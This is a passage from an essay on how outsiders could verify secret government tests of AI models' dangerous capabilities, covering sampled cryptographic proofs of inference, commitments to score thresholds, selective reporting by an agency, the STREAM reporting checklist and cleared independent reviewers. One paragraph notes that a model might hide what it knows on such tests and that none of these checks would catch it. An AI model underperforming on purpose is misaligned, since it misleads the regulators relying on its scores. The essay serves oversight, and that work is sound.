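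Checking only random samples of a calculation takes much less computation and can work on the model that customers use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that lets the tester commit to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in less than six milliseconds, though the method rests on weaker assumptions than a full proof. Song's version also uses samples and, by default, accepts a reply even if just under half the tokens break the agreed rules for choosing them. This check should catch a company that secretly replaces its model with a cheaper one, but it is too lenient for a test score, because changing a single letter can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

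One complaint about Executive Order 14409 is that outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same secret threshold to every company. A far simpler proof could address this. The NSA could publish a commitment to the threshold and another to each model's score, then prove which scores are above the threshold. The proof would take almost no computation because it would compare only two numbers at a time. Each commitment would have to include a secret random number. Otherwise, anyone could uncover a score out of 20 by hashing all 21 possibilities. A hashed benchmark cannot use a secret number like this, because its readers have to compute the hashes themselves. Companies would then know that the NSA had used one threshold for all of them, but not that the scores came from properly run tests.

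### Whether the test measures the danger

None of these methods can prove that a test measures the danger it is meant to measure. In the invented network test, a proof that the model completed 14 of 20 tasks would still mislead readers who did not know about the employee's login. A regulator who overestimates a test's reliability can make worse decisions with its rating than with no rating.

A low score is especially hard to interpret because the model may have been able to do better. The testers may have used poor instructions or left some of its safeguards switched on. Bricman also warns that a model might hide what it knows, and says that hashed benchmarks offer no protection against this. Enclaves and mathematical proofs don't either, because they would accurately record the wrong answers.

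An agency could also choose which results to show. If it committed to ten tests and published only the score that suited it, the proof for that score would still be valid. To prevent this, it could announce before the model arrived which tests it would run, and then report a result for each.

To judge a test, readers mostly need ordinary information about how the testers designed and ran it. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. They wrote it because published reports often left out what outsiders needed to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from that spring. It notes that several developers already give national safety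 institutes many of the details, and argues that publishing more would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

STREAM allows for sensitive details, so an agency could use a similar checklist for classified tests. For each item, the agency could give the information, say it was secret, or name a cleared reviewer who had seen it. Readers would then at least know what was missing. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so someone would have to write equivalent criteria for hacking and nuclear tests.

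An outsider cannot judge from a checklist whether secret questions are any good. Someone with a clearance still has to read them, and that person should not work for the agency that wrote them. GAO's auditors or the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has suggested as assessors could do this. The reviewer could publish an opinion of the test together with the test's fingerprint. An enclave's record or a mathematical proof could then show that each later score came from the same test, so the agency could not quietly switch to an easier one after the review.
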